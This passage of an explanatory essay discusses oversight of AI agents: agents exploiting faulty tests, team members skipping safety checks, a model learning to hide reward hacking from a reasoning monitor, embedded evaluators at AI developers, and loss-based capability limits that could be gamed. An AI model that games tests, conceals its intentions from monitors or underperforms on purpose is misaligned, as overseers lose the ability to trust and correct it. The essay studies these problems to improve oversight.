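These rates may not apply to other kinds of work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

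Cheating agents also tend to cluster, which affects how a company should choose which agents to inspect. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Suppose a company has 100 teams of ten agents, and every agent in ten of those teams cheats. Inspecting all ten agents in one randomly chosen team has a 10 percent chance of finding a cheater. Inspecting one agent in each of ten randomly chosen teams takes the same effort and has about a 65 percent chance.

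The college studies generally treated each institution's response as independent of the others, but rumors like the one in Ohio about abolishing failing grades could spread a practice or at least make it seem acceptable.

### Who checks the work in a team

Teams can also be less careful than a single agent, even when nobody cheats. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), by Srinivasan and colleagues, attributes this partly to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves problems for someone else. Models working in teams checked less, and ignored or deflected problems more often, than the same models working alone.

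Adding agents may not make up for this. Suppose a lone agent checks for a problem 90 percent of the time, but each member of a team of four checks only 30 percent of the time. The chance that at least one member checks is 76 percent if they decide independently, and 30 percent if they all skip the same checks.

Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did giving the team a shared document of safety requirements. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other models may respond differently. Florida's signed data certifications likewise make particular people responsible. This suggests that a company should record which agent was responsible for each check and whether it did the check, as well as whether the team finished the job.

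### Whether a monitor's findings should affect the reward

Once a monitor finds gaming, the developer must decide whether to train the model against it. If the developer does nothing, later training may keep rewarding the same trick. Penalizing the trick makes it less rewarding, as an audit does when it removes false results from a college's count. It also seems odd to pay for a monitor and then ignore its findings in training.

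The argument against training a model on a monitor's verdicts is that the model may learn to evade the monitor rather than stop cheating. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) with a monitor that read a model's written reasoning and could detect reward hacking on coding tasks. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and optimized strongly, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning. Researchers have since found that a model can learn such concealment even when the penalty depends only on its final actions. In any case, visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models are doing, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026.

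Both arguments can be right about the same system. Suppose a model hacks its reward 100 times a week, 95 times with an obvious trick that the monitor catches 90 percent of the time and five times with a subtle one that it catches 10 percent of the time. The monitor reports about 86 hacks. After the developer trains against those reports, the model stops using the obvious trick but uses the subtle one 50 times a week, of which the monitor catches five. The training has halved the hacking, but the monitor's count has fallen by 94 percent, so the developer will greatly overestimate the improvement.

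A developer can avoid some of this by using what the monitor catches to repair the task, such as by fixing a faulty test, rather than to penalize the model. It could also train against one monitor and keep a second monitor and a sample checked by people out of every reward.

Keeping a monitor separate from training is difficult. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one the monitor flags least often, it has selected for fewer flags even though the monitor was never part of the reward. This pressure is weaker than training directly against the monitor, but it grows with the number of versions. Feeding a monitor's findings back into training is easiest to justify when the monitor is hard to fool and the harm is serious, and hardest to justify when the monitor reads the model's reasoning, because the model can change its written reasoning and still behave the same way.

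### Evaluators inside the companies

AI developers need oversight as well. A developer knows far more about its models than a regulator does, and has a financial reason to find them safe enough to release. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies.

Anthropic started with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. In October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto what they published.

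Anthropic could, however, remove any information that wasn't already public. METR published its first assessment under this arrangement in November, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR still had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

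A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic. White (2026) replied on the company's behalf in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White declined to share the full report but gave METR's main finding, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI for research. Anthropic broadly agreed, and White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without making the evidence public.

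Access did give METR grounds to disagree with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Someone who saw only the published report would have had much less basis for disagreeing.

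In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their access is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the mechanisms meant to control them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's internal tests capture behavior such as deception and reward hacking. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

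Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. An agreed scope limits what a clean report can show, since the problem may lie outside that scope. Apollo Research partly addresses this by insisting on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

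Funding is another weak point. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need to be independent, which includes not holding equity in the company they assess or depending on it financially. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Florida's university auditors are in a similar position, but state law at least requires their audits. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

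### Perplexity as a limit on capability

Evaluators also need something to measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a common yardstick for how capable AI models have become. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most AI techniques draw on abilities a model gains in pretraining, when it learns to predict text, so developers should track how well it predicts. Pretraining loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Perplexity expresses the same thing on another scale:

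perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and lower perplexity is better. Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own figures, but raised three objections to basing a limit on it. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, reports them along with figures for several models. One objection is that loss doesn't register what a model gains from later reinforcement learning, as these OpenAI models show:

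| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have allowed o3 and blocked GPT-4.5, although o3 scores 12 points higher on the index.

Kaplan also objects that a developer can change the measured loss by changing the training setup or the test format. A limit reverses the usual incentive, because the developer now gains by making its model look less capable than it is, much as a college would gain if its students were classified as less prepared. Suppose a test contains 1,000 pieces of text, 200 of them standard wording that the model predicts perfectly, and the average loss is 0.80. Removing the standard wording raises the average to 1.00 without changing the model. Each company currently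 measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the figures are falling but not the figures themselves.

The remaining objection is that a limit on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which the limit wouldn't cover and which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* uses open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much progress might continue that way. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as they did for the best such models overall, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. So a limit might at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the estimate applies exactly to the leading companies, especially if a limit left them no other way to improve. Halving the speed could still matter a lot to anyone who wants more time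 to develop safeguards.

Another proposal would restrict the computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, argue that the definition of capability work has to hold up even when companies adjust or relabel their work to escape it. The relabeled transfer students in Ohio suggest that this concern is realistic. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress. They note that counting everything a company does would be the simplest rule, but companies could not then spend the rest of their computing power on safety.

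Kaplan favors several measures together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Any of them could become a target once a limit depended on it. Embedded evaluators could make the loss figure harder to manipulate by choosing the test text and running the measurement themselves. That would stop a company from adjusting the test's format, but it wouldn't stop the shift toward reinforcement learning.
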